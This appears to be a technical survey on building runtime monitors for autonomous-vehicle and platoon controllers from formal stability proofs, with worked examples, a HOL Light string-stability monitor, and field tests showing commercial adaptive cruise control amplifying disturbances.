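# Runtime monitors derived from stability and safety proofs for autonomous vehicle controllers

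## Stability proofs, traces and monitors

A runtime monitor is a program that reads the recorded states and commands of a system and reports whether a stated condition holds. For an autonomous vehicle, that condition can come from a proof that the vehicle will stay safe, or will settle back after a disturbance, as long as certain inequalities hold. The monitor checks those inequalities while the vehicle drives, or afterwards on a recording.

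Static verification proves a property of a model or program before it runs. It covers every case in the model, including cases that no test drive would produce, but it covers only the model. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) points out that this leaves open which property to monitor at run time and what a satisfied monitor implies about the safety of the real system.

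### The control loop

When a car follows another on a straight road, its sensors measure the gap and the speeds. The controller, the software that turns this measured state into steering and acceleration commands, computes a new command. The plant, the physical system under control (here the following car), responds to the command, the gap changes, and the sensors measure again.

Production-grade driving software such as Autoware, an open-source platform that researchers and companies use on real vehicles, runs the same loop with more variables. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) models Autoware's controller with a state consisting of a position in the plane, a heading and a speed *v*. At each step the controller picks a target point on the planned route, computes a steering angle δ and an acceleration *a*, and holds both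 constant until the next step, by default 0.03 seconds later. In the differential equations for the plant, the speed changes at rate *a* and the heading at rate *v* tan(δ)/*L*, where *L* is the distance between the axles.

### Safety, liveness and stability

A safety property requires that the system never reach a bad state, such as a gap of zero to the car ahead. A liveness property requires that the system eventually reach a goal, such as a gap within a metre of the desired 30 metres. Stability concerns how the system responds to disturbances. If the car ahead slows briefly and the gap shrinks, the gap should return to 30 metres rather than swing more and more widely.

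Tan and Platzer (2020), in *Deductive Stability Proofs for Ordinary Differential Equations*, argue that a controller must meet three requirements, which they illustrate with a motor that balances a rod upright on a pivot. The motor must never apply a dangerous torque, must bring the rod upright, and must return it there after a nudge.

Their definition of stability is the standard one. Let *x* be the deviation from the desired state, and ‖*x*‖ its size.

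- The desired state is *stable* if for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every run starting with ‖*x*‖ < δ keeps ‖*x*‖ < ε at all later times.
- It is *attractive* if there is a δ > 0 such that in every run starting with ‖*x*‖ < δ, the deviation tends to zero.
- It is *asymptotically stable* if it is both.

Neither stability nor attractivity implies the other. A frictionless pendulum hanging at rest is stable but not attractive, because after a small push it keeps swinging slightly forever. Lines of vehicles also need string stability, which means that a spacing error shrinks as it passes from one vehicle to the next.

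Stability proofs are much rarer than safety proofs in the research literature. *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveyed 104 papers on software-controlled machines and labelled each guarantee by type. Safety made up 27% of the labels and stability 3%.

### Assumptions, condition, property

The proofs behind these monitors all have the form "if assumptions A hold and the controller meets condition C, then property P holds." The assumptions in A are about the plant, the sensors and the surroundings, while C restricts the controller's commands or settings.

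The car-following example is small enough to prove by hand. Let *e* be the spacing error, the gap minus 30 metres. Once a second, the controller sets the closing speed *u*, the follower's speed minus the speed of the car ahead.

- **A:** the car ahead holds its speed, the follower drives at exactly the commanded speed, and the sensor shows the true gap.
- **C:** *u* lies between 0.1*e* and *e*.
- **P:** the spacing error is asymptotically stable at zero.

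Under A, the error one second later is *e* − *u*, which under C lies between 0 and 0.9*e*. The error therefore shrinks by at least a tenth at every step, so after *k* steps it is at most 0.9^*k* times its initial value, which tends to zero. The same inequality also gives a safety property, that a gap starting above 30 metres never falls below 30, and a liveness property, that an error of 10 metres drops below 1 metre within 22 seconds.

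Real proofs are far longer, and people make mistakes in them. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against a fixed set of logical rules as a person builds it. *Formal Verification of Platoon Control Strategies* (Rashid, Siddique and Hasan, 2018) uses a proof assistant called HOL Light, whose trusted core is only about 400 lines of code. The checking does catch errors. *How Deduction Systems Can Help You To Verify Stability Properties* (Gleirscher, Massoud and colleagues, 2024) cites a machine-checked proof about a pendulum on a cart that corrected errors in an earlier manual proof. Proof assistants also help anyone building a monitor, because their users have to write the assumptions down.

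Li and colleagues state the step from proof to road as a formula. Write Ĝ for the guarantee about the model and G for the matching guarantee about the deployed system. Then

(the model satisfies Ĝ) and (A holds) ⇒ (the real system satisfies G).

The middle term is the weakest. Across the survey, 53.8% of the assumption labels concerned the model and only 8.5% concerned sensing and perception. The survey interprets this as a sign that many papers take good sensing for granted, which is a problem because an assumption must be stated before it can be monitored.

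Some assumptions also can't be checked before deployment because they depend on an environment the developer doesn't yet know, as Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*. They propose proving the guarantee beforehand, subject to the assumptions, and monitoring the assumptions afterwards. A single monitor for the whole assumption A usually isn't feasible, so *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021) proposes splitting A into parts that existing monitors can check and combining the results logically. With redundant sensors, for example, the assumption may be that at least one of them works, which is an "or" of separate checks.

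### Checking a trace row by row

A trace, or log, is a time-stamped sequence of recorded states and commands. The sampling period is the time between consecutive records. Here is an invented five-row trace of the car-following example, with a sampling period of one second. The last column compares the gap that A predicts with the gap in the following row.

| Time (s) | Gap (m) | Error *e* (m) | Closing speed *u* (m/s) | Range that C allows | C | Predicted next gap (m) | A |
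|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 to 10.0 | pass | 37.0 | pass |
| 1 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 to 7.0 | **fail** | 36.5 | pass |
| 2 | 36.5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 0.65 to 6.5 | pass | 34.0 | pass |
| 3 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 to 4.0 | pass | 32.5 | **fail** |
| 4 | 31.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.12 to 1.2 | pass | 30.8 | open |

At 1 second the controller closed the gap too slowly, so C fails. At 3 seconds the command was fine, but the gap was 31.2 metres, while A predicts 32.5. The car ahead may have braked, or the sensor may have misread the gap; the monitor can't distinguish the two from these columns.

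The last row stays open because the check on A needs the row after it. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) describes a monitor with the same delay. It estimates a rate of change from two consecutive samples, so it must wait for one more observation before giving a verdict. The paper also gives a bound on the estimate's error that is proportional to the sampling period.

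### What a pass and a failure mean

When the checks pass, the proved guarantee applies to the real car only if they cover every assumption. The checks in the toy log don't cover the assumption that the sensor is accurate. If the sensor always reads 2 metres too long, the predicted and recorded gaps are wrong by the same amount, so the check on A passes in every row. The log shows the gap settling at 30 metres while the true gap settles at 28.

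The monitor can also misinterpret its input. Sokolsky and colleagues consider software that receives its data through an input library, which may change the data's format. They therefore add another verification step before deployment to make sure that an alarm corresponds to a broken assumption.

When C fails, P is no longer guaranteed but may still hold, because C is usually sufficient for P without being necessary. In the row at 1 second, C fails, but the error still falls from 7.0 to 6.5 metres. A controller that removed 5% of the error every second would fail C in every row and still converge. A monitor's report of a violation is a false alarm if the property of interest held in that run.

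Ishii measured how often this happens by cutting simulated Autoware drives into short windows, each of which follows the vehicle towards one target point. Every window that passed the checks reached its target. Among the windows that failed, the share of false alarms depended heavily on the tolerances. In the simpler of two simulators, with tolerances of 0.2 metres in position and 3.2 metres per second in speed, 4.5% of all windows failed a check but still reached the target, and 1.5% failed and missed it, so three in four failures were false alarms. With the speed tolerance cut to 0.8 metres per second, the figures were 1.1% and 5.7%, so most windows that failed a check did miss their targets.

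The same caution applies to proofs attempted at design time. Gleirscher and colleagues derive constraints under which their method proves a pendulum stable, and note that unsatisfiable constraints permit no conclusion about stability, since a different proof might still succeed. How strongly an alarm indicates danger depends on how much stricter the monitored condition is than the property requires. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* gives an upper bound on the chance that the system is safe once an assumption has failed, provided the assumption is "safety-relevant" as well as sufficient. If that bound is low, an alarm is strong evidence of danger.

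### Why a finite trace cannot refute convergence

Every trace is finite, but many properties concern all future time. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) calls the beginning of a run definitive for a property if every possible continuation satisfies the property. For example, if the property is "the gap is at some point between 29 and 31 metres", a trace is definitive once the gap has been in that range. A trace with a collision shows that "the car never hits the one ahead" is violated, because every continuation also violates it.

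By the standard definitions, a property is a safety property if every violation shows up in some finite trace. It is a liveness property if every finite trace can be extended to one that satisfies it, so a finite trace can never refute a liveness property.

Convergence is even harder to monitor, because a finite trace can neither confirm nor refute it. Tan and Platzer restate "the deviation tends to zero" as the condition that, for every ε > 0, the deviation is eventually always within ε. A car whose error stays at 5 metres for an hour might begin to converge in the next second, and one whose error stays at one centimetre might start to oscillate.

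*Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, describes monitors with three verdicts: true, false and "?". Verdicts of true and false are permanent. A property is monitorable if, whatever the trace so far, some continuation would lead to true or false. "Always *p*" is monitorable because one moment without *p* makes it false. "Eventually always *p*", the form that convergence takes for each fixed ε, is not monitorable because, without information about the system beyond the trace, the monitor would output "?" forever.

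Lyapunov stability, the other half of asymptotic stability, requires that for each ε there is some δ such that every run starting within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it. For a fixed δ and ε, staying within ε is a safety property, and a single trace can refute it. But that trace doesn't refute stability, because a smaller δ might still work.

So to monitor a stability theorem, we replace its limit with a condition on single steps that implies the limit. In the toy example, "the error tends to zero" becomes "at every step, the error shrinks by at least a tenth". This has the form "always *p*", and one pair of rows can refute it. Yu and colleagues do the same with Lyapunov functions, which are functions of the state that are zero at the goal, positive elsewhere and decreasing along every run. Their monitor reports the states at which the function breaks one of these conditions, not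 violations of stability itself.

The step condition is stricter than the limit, which is why the false alarms occur. A deadline is another possible translation. "The error is below 1 metre within 22 seconds" is a safety property, and a 22-second log is enough to check it.

### Online and offline monitoring

Offline monitoring checks a recorded log after the run, while online monitoring checks the system as it runs. According to *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017), offline monitoring interferes with the system only through logging, but online monitoring adds code to the running system and unavoidably slows it.

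Online monitors must also run within fixed resources. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schwenger, 2020) describes RTLola, a language for writing monitor conditions. An RTLola monitor can evaluate a condition whenever a relevant sensor reading arrives. The language rules out requirements such as "every request must be granted within a second", because the monitor would have to store the arrival time of each pending request, and there is no limit on the number of pending requests.

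Developers can also check online monitors offline. They mark the moments in old recordings when they expect an alarm, run the monitor on those recordings, and compare its alarms with the marks. A mismatch usually means that someone wrote the condition incorrectly or that two people understood the requirement differently.

The same formula can often be used both offline and online. Rashid and colleagues demonstrated their platoon monitor on logged data and describe how to build it into a running controller. Ishii also worked offline but judges the check light enough to run online. The two uses differ in what an alarm can achieve. In the toy log, C depends only on the current row, so an online monitor could have caught the closing speed of 0.5 metres per second before the command took effect and substituted 0.7. The check on A compares the current row with the next one, so it can detect a broken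 assumption only after the car has moved.

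## A monitor for vehicle platoons from a proof in HOL Light

A platoon is a line of vehicles that drive close behind one another, each controlling its own distance to the vehicle ahead. Short gaps save fuel and road space, but an error in one gap disturbs the next. If every vehicle brakes slightly harder than the one in front, a small slowdown at the head of the line becomes hard braking at the tail. In a string stable platoon, spacing errors shrink from gap to gap. In this section, "stable" means string stable.

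Rashid and colleagues used HOL Light to prove the conditions under which several platoon control laws are string stable, and they turned those conditions into monitors. The condition for the simplest law is a single inequality, short enough to derive by hand.

### The platoon model

Under the simplest law, every vehicle has the same mass *m*, senses only the vehicle directly ahead, and tries to keep the same gap at every speed. Let *x*ₙ be the distance of vehicle *n* from its assigned place in the moving line, and *v*ₙ the rate at which that distance changes. The controller gives vehicle *n* the acceleration

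d*v*ₙ/d*t* = (*k*/*m*)(*x*ₙ₋₁ − *x*ₙ) + (*c*/*m*)(*v*ₙ₋₁ − *v*ₙ).

The vehicle behaves as if a spring of stiffness *k* and a damper of strength *c* connected it to the vehicle ahead, except that they act only on the follower. The constants *k* and *c* are the controller's gains, which set how strongly it reacts to an error in the gap and to a difference in speed, respectively.

The spacing error behind vehicle *n* is *z*ₙ = *x*ₙ − *x*ₙ₊₁. Subtracting the equation for vehicle *n*+1 from the one for vehicle *n* gives an equation in the errors alone, with a prime for each time derivative:

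*z*ₙ″ + (*c*/*m*)*z*ₙ′ + (*k*/*m*)*z*ₙ = (*c*/*m*)*z*ₙ₋₁′ + (*k*/*m*)*z*ₙ₋₁.

The error in the gap ahead appears on the right-hand side as an input, and the left-hand side describes how the error in the next gap responds.

### From the equation to a gain at each frequency

A disturbance is a sum of sine waves. Each wave has a frequency ω, in radians per second, and one cycle takes 2π/ω seconds. Because the equation is linear, a steady wave in one gap produces a wave of the same frequency in the next gap. The size of the second wave divided by the size of the first is the gain at ω. (This is a different use of the word from the controller's gains *k* and *c*.)

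Engineers calculate it with the Laplace transform, which replaces each time derivative with multiplication by a variable *s*. The spacing-error equation then becomes a fraction, the transfer function:

*Z*ₙ/*Z*ₙ₋₁ = (*c s* + *k*)/(*m s*² + *c s* + *k*).

The gain at ω is the absolute value of this fraction at *s* = *i*ω, where *i* is the square root of −1.

Most of the work in the HOL Light proof goes into a lemma that derives this fraction from the differential equation. The lemma requires that the errors have the necessary derivatives and Laplace transforms, that they start from zero, and that the fraction's denominator isn't zero. It also uses a library of theorems about the Laplace transform. According to *Formalization of Transform Methods using HOL Light* (2017), from the same research group, the basic Laplace and Fourier libraries took about 8,000 lines of code and 700 hours of work.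 The example applications in that paper then took only 1,600 lines and 8 hours.

The main theorem for this law has the form described in the previous section. If the vehicles obey the differential equation, and the parameters and ω satisfy certain constraints, then the gain is below 1 for every pair of successive gaps. A second theorem extends the result to all the control laws in the paper, including laws that use both the vehicle ahead and the one behind, and one that uses the leader's speed.

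The definition of stability in these theorems takes ω as an input, so it applies to one frequency at a time. The usual definition is stronger. For example, *A unified dynamical modeling framework for cruise control and adaptive cruise control* (Shang and Wang, 2026) calls a platoon string stable only if the gain is at most 1 at every frequency.

### The monitored condition

To find where the gain is below 1, compare the squared sizes of the numerator and the denominator at *s* = *i*ω:

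*k*² + *c*²ω² < (*k* − *m*ω²)² + *c*²ω².

The term *c*²ω² cancels. Expanding the bracket leaves 0 < *m*²ω⁴ − 2*km*ω², and for any ω above zero this means

ω² > 2*k*/*m*.

The damping *c* has dropped out. It affects how much a wave grows or shrinks, but not which waves grow.

For a car of 1,000 kg with *k* = 1,000 N/m and *c* = 2,000 N s/m, 2*k*/*m* is 2, so the threshold is √2, or about 1.41 rad/s, a cycle of 4.4 seconds. At ω = 2 rad/s the gain is √(17/25), or 0.82, and the condition holds. After eight successive gaps, an error at this frequency shrinks to about a fifth of its original size. At ω = 1 rad/s the gain is √(5/4), or 1.12, and the condition fails. Growth of 12% may be hard to notice in one gap, but after eight gaps the error is about 2.4 times its original size.

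### Checking a list of events

The monitor's input is an execution, which is a list of events. Each event pairs a tuple of platoon data with a frequency ω. The tuple contains the positions *x*, the number of vehicles, *m*, *k*, *c* and six further parameters for the other control laws. For the constant-spacing law, the monitor requires two predicates of every event:

- *P*₁: the tuple describes a valid platoon. For example, the mass is positive and there is more than one vehicle.
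- *P*₂: ω is positive and 2*k*/*m* < ω².

In temporal logic the requirement is "always *P*₁ and always *P*₂", so a single bad event violates it. Here are four invented events, all with *c* = 2,000 N s/m. The last column shows the gain that the transfer function predicts and isn't part of the monitor.

| Event | *m* (kg) | *k* (N/m) | ω (rad/s) | 2*k*/*m* | ω² | *P*₂ | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
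| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | pass | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | **fail** | 1.12 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | **fail** | 1.21 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | pass | 0.78 |

Event 2 fails because the disturbance is slower than in event 1. Event 3 has the original disturbance but triple the stiffness. In event 4 the vehicles are heavier, which lowers the threshold again.

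Rashid and colleagues automated the check with MONITOR_TAC, a tactic, or small program that carries out proof steps inside HOL Light. It takes an execution and proves that both predicates hold for every event in it, so a successful check produces a HOL Light theorem. On average, it took 3 seconds to check an execution of 1,000 different events, which would cover 100 seconds of driving at ten events per second.

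The test measured speed and showed that the tactic works, but the executions were pseudo-randomly generated, so it doesn't show how often real platoons violate the condition. It is also unclear whether proving a theorem for each log is worth the computing time, because an ordinary program can compare 2*k*/*m* with ω² almost instantly, and that comparison is the least doubtful part of the procedure.

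For online use, the paper suggests adding the condition to the controller's code as a post-condition, which the program checks after each step. Alternatively, existing tools can generate a monitor from the temporal-logic formula. Engineers could also run the check on logs from existing controllers or early prototypes without knowing theorem proving.

The paper proposes extending the work to platoons of vehicles with different masses and to platoons in which an attacker changes the gains of some vehicles. The monitor would detect such a change, as in event 3, but only if the attacked vehicle reported its true gains. Two of the paper's three authors later co-wrote a survey, *Formal Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Theorem Proving* (Rashid, Siddique and Tahar, 2020). The survey's example of proved safety at run time comes from VeriPhy, another group's tool for turning verified models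 into controller programs with verified monitors.

### Finding the frequency in a log

The monitor needs *k*, *c*, *m* and ω in every event, but ordinary driving logs contain none of them. For example, *openACC* (Makridis, Mattas and colleagues, 2020) describes OpenACC, a public collection of car-following recordings whose columns give the time, each car's position and speed, the gaps between cars, and whether a person or the car's own system was driving. The mass is easy to look up, but the gains are in the controller's software, which the platoon's developer can read and an outside tester usually can't.

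The frequency is harder to obtain because it describes the disturbance rather than a setting of the platoon. An engineer has to estimate it from a spectrum, which gives the strength of each sine wave that makes up a stretch of the log. A 60-second window can separate waves about 0.1 rad/s apart, which is fine enough for a threshold of 1.41 rad/s. But it yields only one spectrum per minute, and the monitor requires a frequency with every event.

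A spectrum also contains many frequencies at once, for example when a driver taps the brake. To apply the theorem correctly, the engineer needs a separate event for every wave of noticeable size, because a monitor that receives only the strongest wave can miss a weaker one that grows. Suppose that the error in the first gap consists of a 10-centimetre wave at 2 rad/s and a 5-centimetre wave at 1 rad/s. The stronger wave passes the monitor's check. Eight gaps later it has shrunk to about 2 centimetres, while the weaker one has grown to 12. Noise and the sampling rate complicate the estimate further, as a later section explains.

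### What a pass leaves open

The theorem assumes that the vehicles obey the differential equation at all times, but the monitor never checks this. The tuple includes the positions, but *P*₂ uses only *k*, *m* and ω, so the monitor gives the same verdicts for a platoon with worn brakes as for a perfect one. The section on ModelPlex covers testing whether the plant obeys its model.

This gap can produce wrong passes even with healthy vehicles. *Disturbance Propagation in Vehicle Strings* (Seiler, Pant and Hedrick, 2004) works through an example with the same gains as above, *k*/*m* = 1 and *c*/*m* = 2. It then adds two realistic lags, a 0.1-second lag in the engine and brakes and a controller filter with a time constant of 0.05 seconds. These raise the highest gain at any frequency from 1.15 (at 0.71 rad/s) in the ideal model to 1.21 (at 0.93 rad/s).

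The threshold also changes. Putting ω = 2 rad/s into their transfer function gives a gain of 1.02, compared with 0.82 in the ideal model. Event 1 in the table would therefore pass even though the error would grow from gap to gap. The effect is small, but it makes a pass near the threshold unreliable, so a sensible monitor would require a margin.

String stability also doesn't guarantee that vehicles won't collide. The theorem limits the ratio between successive errors but not the size of the first one. If the leader brakes hard enough, the second vehicle can hit it, even if the errors would have shrunk from there down the platoon.

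### Slow disturbances always grow under constant spacing

For any positive *k*, the condition ω² > 2*k*/*m* fails once the disturbance is slow enough. A softer controller with *k* = 100 N/m lowers the threshold from 1.41 to 0.45 rad/s, so only waves with cycles longer than 14 seconds grow, but it also lets the gaps stray further before it corrects them. Seiler and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between limiting the first spacing error and limiting how errors spread.

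A more sophisticated control law doesn't help, as long as it is linear and uses only the distance to the vehicle ahead to hold a constant gap. Earlier researchers had shown string instability for particular laws of this kind; Seiler and colleagues proved it for all of them. (The law above also uses the relative speed, but that is just the rate at which the distance changes, so the result covers it.) They assume identical vehicles with identical controllers, and a linear vehicle model in which force determines acceleration and so, after two integrations, position. For any such platoon whose control loops are stable, the gain |*T*(*i*ω)| must satisfy

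∫ ln |*T*(*i*ω)| dω/ω² ≥ 0, with the integral running from zero to infinity.

The logarithm is positive where waves grow and negative where they shrink. No vehicle can follow very fast vibrations, so the gain tends to zero at high frequencies, and this part of the integral is negative. A positive part must offset it, so the gain must be above 1 at some frequencies. The factor dω/ω² corresponds to a small step in cycle length, so in a plot of the logarithm of the gain against cycle length, the area of growth is at least as large as the area of shrinkage.

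They also simulated six cars, 5 metres apart, whose leader accelerated from rest to 20 metres per second in 12 seconds. The cars farthest from the leader had the largest peak errors.

This result limits what the HOL Light monitor can add for constant spacing. It is already known before the first drive that such a platoon amplifies slow disturbances. If the gains and masses stay fixed, only ω varies between events, so the monitor reports how slow the disturbance was. Seiler and colleagues note that spacing errors in practice have most of their energy at low frequencies. A monitor given every wave in a real log would therefore report a failure most of the time. These failures would not strictly be false alarms, because the waves do grow. Whether they matter depends on the length of the platoon. At a gain of 1.12, an error grows by 40% over three gaps and almost tenfold over twenty.

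When each car in the example also receives the leader's position by radio and gives it equal weight, the highest gain falls from 1.21 to 0.605. Tracking both the car behind and the car ahead needs no radio, but Seiler and colleagues show that a symmetric version of this scheme still becomes more sensitive to disturbances as the platoon grows.

### Gaps that grow with speed

The other remedy is to give up the constant gap. Under the speed-dependent law that Rashid and colleagues also formalised, the desired gap increases by *h* metres for every metre per second of speed. The constant *h*, in seconds, is the time headway. The spacing-error equation becomes

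*z*ₙ″ + ((*c* + *kh*)/*m*)*z*ₙ′ + (*k*/*m*)*z*ₙ = (*c*/*m*)*z*ₙ₋₁′ + (*k*/*m*)*z*ₙ₋₁.

The only change is the extra damping *kh* on the left. Each vehicle now resists changes in its own speed, and the input from the gap ahead is no stronger than before. The gain is below 1 when

*k*² + *c*²ω² < (*k* − *m*ω²)² + (*c* + *kh*)²ω².

This time the damping terms don't cancel. Expanding, and dividing by ω², leaves

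*m*²ω² > *k*(2*m* − 2*ch* − *kh*²).

With *h* = 0 this is the old condition. But if the bracket on the right is zero or negative, the inequality holds for every ω above zero. The platoon is string stable at all frequencies when

*kh*² + 2*ch* ≥ 2*m*.

For the example car this becomes *h*² + 4*h* ≥ 2, which holds when *h* is at least √6 − 2, or about 0.45 seconds. With a headway of 1 second, the wave at 1 rad/s that used to grow by 12% per gap has a gain of 0.75, and after eight gaps less than a tenth of it remains. But headway takes up road space. At 30 metres per second, a headway of 0.45 seconds adds 13.5 metres to every gap.

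Other authors derive the same condition in different ways. Shang and Wang write it as 1 ≤ *k*₂τ + ½*k*₁τ², where *k*₁ = *k*/*m*, *k*₂ = *c*/*m* and τ = *h*. Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, start from a general model in which acceleration depends on the gap, the vehicle's own speed and the speed of the vehicle ahead. For this law, their criterion reduces to the headway condition, which cannot hold when *h* = 0, consistent with the constant-spacing result. In 2009, Klinge and Middleton derived a formula for the smallest headway that guarantees string stability in a broader class of linear systems.

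Korbmacher and colleagues also discuss a stricter property, overdamped string stability, in which disturbances die out along the line without oscillation. This property also rules out collisions during car-following. For the example car, their inequalities raise the minimum headway only slightly, from 0.45 to 0.5 seconds.

The headway condition doesn't contain ω, so a monitor for it doesn't need a spectrum. If *k*, *c*, *h* and *m* never changed, a single check before departure would be enough. The check belongs at run time because drivers can usually select the headway with a button, and the mass depends on the load. If the example car's mass doubled while its controller kept commanding the same forces, the minimum headway would rise from 0.45 to 0.83 seconds. A platoon with a headway of 0.6 seconds would be stable when empty and unstable when fully loaded, and a monitor that received the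 mass as an input could warn about it.

Sending the leader's speed to every vehicle has the same mathematical effect as a headway. In the HOL Light paper's control law for this case, an extra damping constant *c*ₐ replaces *kh*, and the condition for all frequencies is *c*ₐ² + 2*cc*ₐ ≥ 2*km*. The example car needs a *c*ₐ of about 450 N s/m, and its gaps can stay constant.

### Commercial cruise control on a test road

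Many production cars offer adaptive cruise control (ACC), which measures the distance to the car ahead and is usually designed to hold a constant time headway. ACC could therefore be string stable, and several groups have tested this by recording cars with ACC following one another.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. In most tests, a single car with ACC followed a lead car through a set programme of speed changes while GPS receivers recorded both. The manufacturers don't publish their control laws, so the team added a sensor delay to the speed-dependent law and searched for the gains, headway, delay and standstill gap that best reproduced the follower's recorded speed. In the fitted models, all seven cars were string unstable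 at both the shortest and the longest headway setting.

Their fitted values can be substituted into the headway condition. Dividing the condition by 2*m* gives (*c*/*m*)*h* + ½(*k*/*m*)*h*² ≥ 1, and the table shows the left-hand side for each car. The calculation ignores the delay, which the team's analysis includes.

| Car | Shortest headway (s) | Left-hand side (needs 1) | Longest headway (s) | Left-hand side (needs 1) |
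|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, full-size sedan | 0.82 | 0.29 | 2.05 | 0.37 |
| B, compact sedan | 0.73 | 0.15 | 2.02 | 0.28 |
| C, compact hybrid | 0.91 | 0.26 | 1.99 | 0.34 |
| D, compact SUV | 0.54 | 0.16 | 1.85 | 0.45 |
| E, compact SUV | 1.13 | 0.22 | 1.79 | 0.34 |
| F, mid-size SUV | 0.70 | 0.15 | 1.73 | 0.35 |
| G, full-size SUV | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.76 | 0.30 |

No car gets even halfway to meeting the stability condition. Their headways are longer than the example car needs, but their gains are far weaker. Car A at its shortest setting has *k*/*m* = 0.052 and *c*/*m* = 0.338, compared with 1 and 2 in the example. With those gains it would need a headway of about 2.5 seconds. Korbmacher and colleagues attribute the instability to manufacturers' preference for comfort and smooth driving, which makes the systems slow to respond.

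Car B had the worst fit on the data used to set the gains, but the largest error in any single test came from car C, the hybrid, whose modelled gap was off by 9.5 metres in the test with sudden dips in speed. Car C brakes much better than it accelerates, which makes it hard to describe with a single pair of gains. Even so, the condition fails by such a wide margin that errors in the fitted gains would have to be very large for it to hold.

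The same formulas show that car A at its shortest setting, again without the delay, amplifies waves with cycles longer than about 23 seconds. These are slow changes of speed that a passenger would barely notice as a disturbance. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026), which analyses modelled lines of mixed traffic, likewise finds that amplification occurs mainly at low frequencies. It also finds that gains only slightly above 1 can produce a large effect over a long line, and that amplification weakens as speed rises.

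### Growth along real platoons

A fitted model is indirect evidence, so Gunter and colleagues also tested seven cars of model A in a line behind an automated lead car, all seven at the shortest headway setting. Once the line was steady at 50 mph, the leader slowed to 44. Each car braked harder than the one before it, and the last dropped below 25 mph, the lowest speed at which its ACC works, so the system handed control back to the driver. The 6 mph disturbance had grown to 25 mph over seven followers, an average of about 23% per car.

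In a simulation of the fitted model with the same leader, the last car slowed only to a little under 34 mph. The model correctly classified the platoon as unstable but underestimated how unstable it was. A monitor that relied on the fitted gains would have the same bias and could misclassify a car close to the stability limit.

OpenACC covers more manufacturers. Its first release contains about 24 hours of driving with 16 vehicles, 11 of them with commercial ACC, and the data for every car were recorded ten times a second. Makridis and colleagues judged string stability without a model, by comparing the size of the leader's speed change with that of each follower. On public motorways in Italy, other drivers kept cutting in, so the team moved to a test track in Sweden with five cars and more precise instruments. There, the leader's driver lowered the ACC's set speed, waited for the car to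 slow, and restored the setting. Before each change, the first and last drivers confirmed by radio that the line had settled.

The speed changes grew towards the back, especially at short headways. The systems in four cars on the track also took an estimated 1.9 to 2.7 seconds to respond, even though radar can measure the leader's speed almost at once. The platoon equation does not include this delay.

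Later tests mostly gave the same result. Korbmacher and colleagues conclude in their review that the ACC systems now in commercial vehicles aren't string stable. The evidence includes tests of ten cars that Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) ran on a proving ground in Hungary and reported in *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*. In another test, seven cars drove nearly 500 kilometres on public roads in the Netherlands, and lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable to keep together safely.

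The studies differ on whether a longer headway removes the instability. According to the review, longer settings promoted stability in the OpenACC data, but every car that Gunter's team tested was unstable even at its longest setting. In the table, the longer setting brings the left-hand side closer to 1 in every car without reaching it, so waves should grow more slowly. Slow growth can be hard to detect in a line of five cars over a few minutes of driving, which may explain the disagreement. The two teams also tested different cars, which could contribute to it.

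It is less clear whether ACC is worse than human drivers. In OpenACC's recordings, people anticipated speed changes further ahead and absorbed them, while the ACC systems amplified them. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) reports larger oscillations for ACC than for human drivers in all four of its scenarios, but the scenarios were simulations calibrated on a single ACC system. However, the review describes an experiment in which 22 people driving round a circular track produced a traffic jam without any obstacle. Gunter and colleagues caution that commercial ACC may still amplify disturbances less than people do.

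Other proposals aim to fix ACC without radio links. Donà, Mattas and colleagues (2022), in *Multianticipation for string stable Adaptive Cruise Control and increased motorway capacity*, propose using radar to track two vehicles ahead instead of one, which they find sufficient for string stability in a wide range of scenarios. Shang and Wang keep the ACC law but change when it takes over from ordinary cruise control, which holds a set speed and ignores the car ahead. Their model blends the two according to the gap and the speed. In a simulated line of ten cars, the leader's speed varied between 21 and 24.5 metres per second. The last car's speed varied between about 17 and 28 with pure ACC, and between about 21 and 25 with the blend. The effective gains in the stability condition change with the blend as the car drives, so a runtime check would have new values to test even when nobody changes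 the settings.

### Measuring the gain directly

For cars whose controller gains are secret, a monitor could measure the property itself instead of checking the theorem's condition. *Driving Towards Stability and Efficiency* (2024) does this for commercial ACC. It treats the leader's speed disturbance as the input and the follower's speed or spacing deviation as the output, and estimates the largest gain from input to output using recorded trajectories. The method still assumes that the platoon is linear, but it doesn't need values for *k*, *c*, *m* or *h*, and it avoids the biases that come from fitting a particular model.

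Such a measurement would have caught the wrong pass in the example with the lags, where the model predicts a gain of 0.82 and the true gain is 1.02. But it can only detect growth at frequencies that occur in the log. If the leader holds a steady speed for an hour, the log contains almost no disturbance to compare, and an unstable platoon looks the same as a stable one. The headway condition covers every frequency, including those that haven't occurred yet, but only if the cars behave like the equation.

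## Lyapunov and barrier functions as runtime checks

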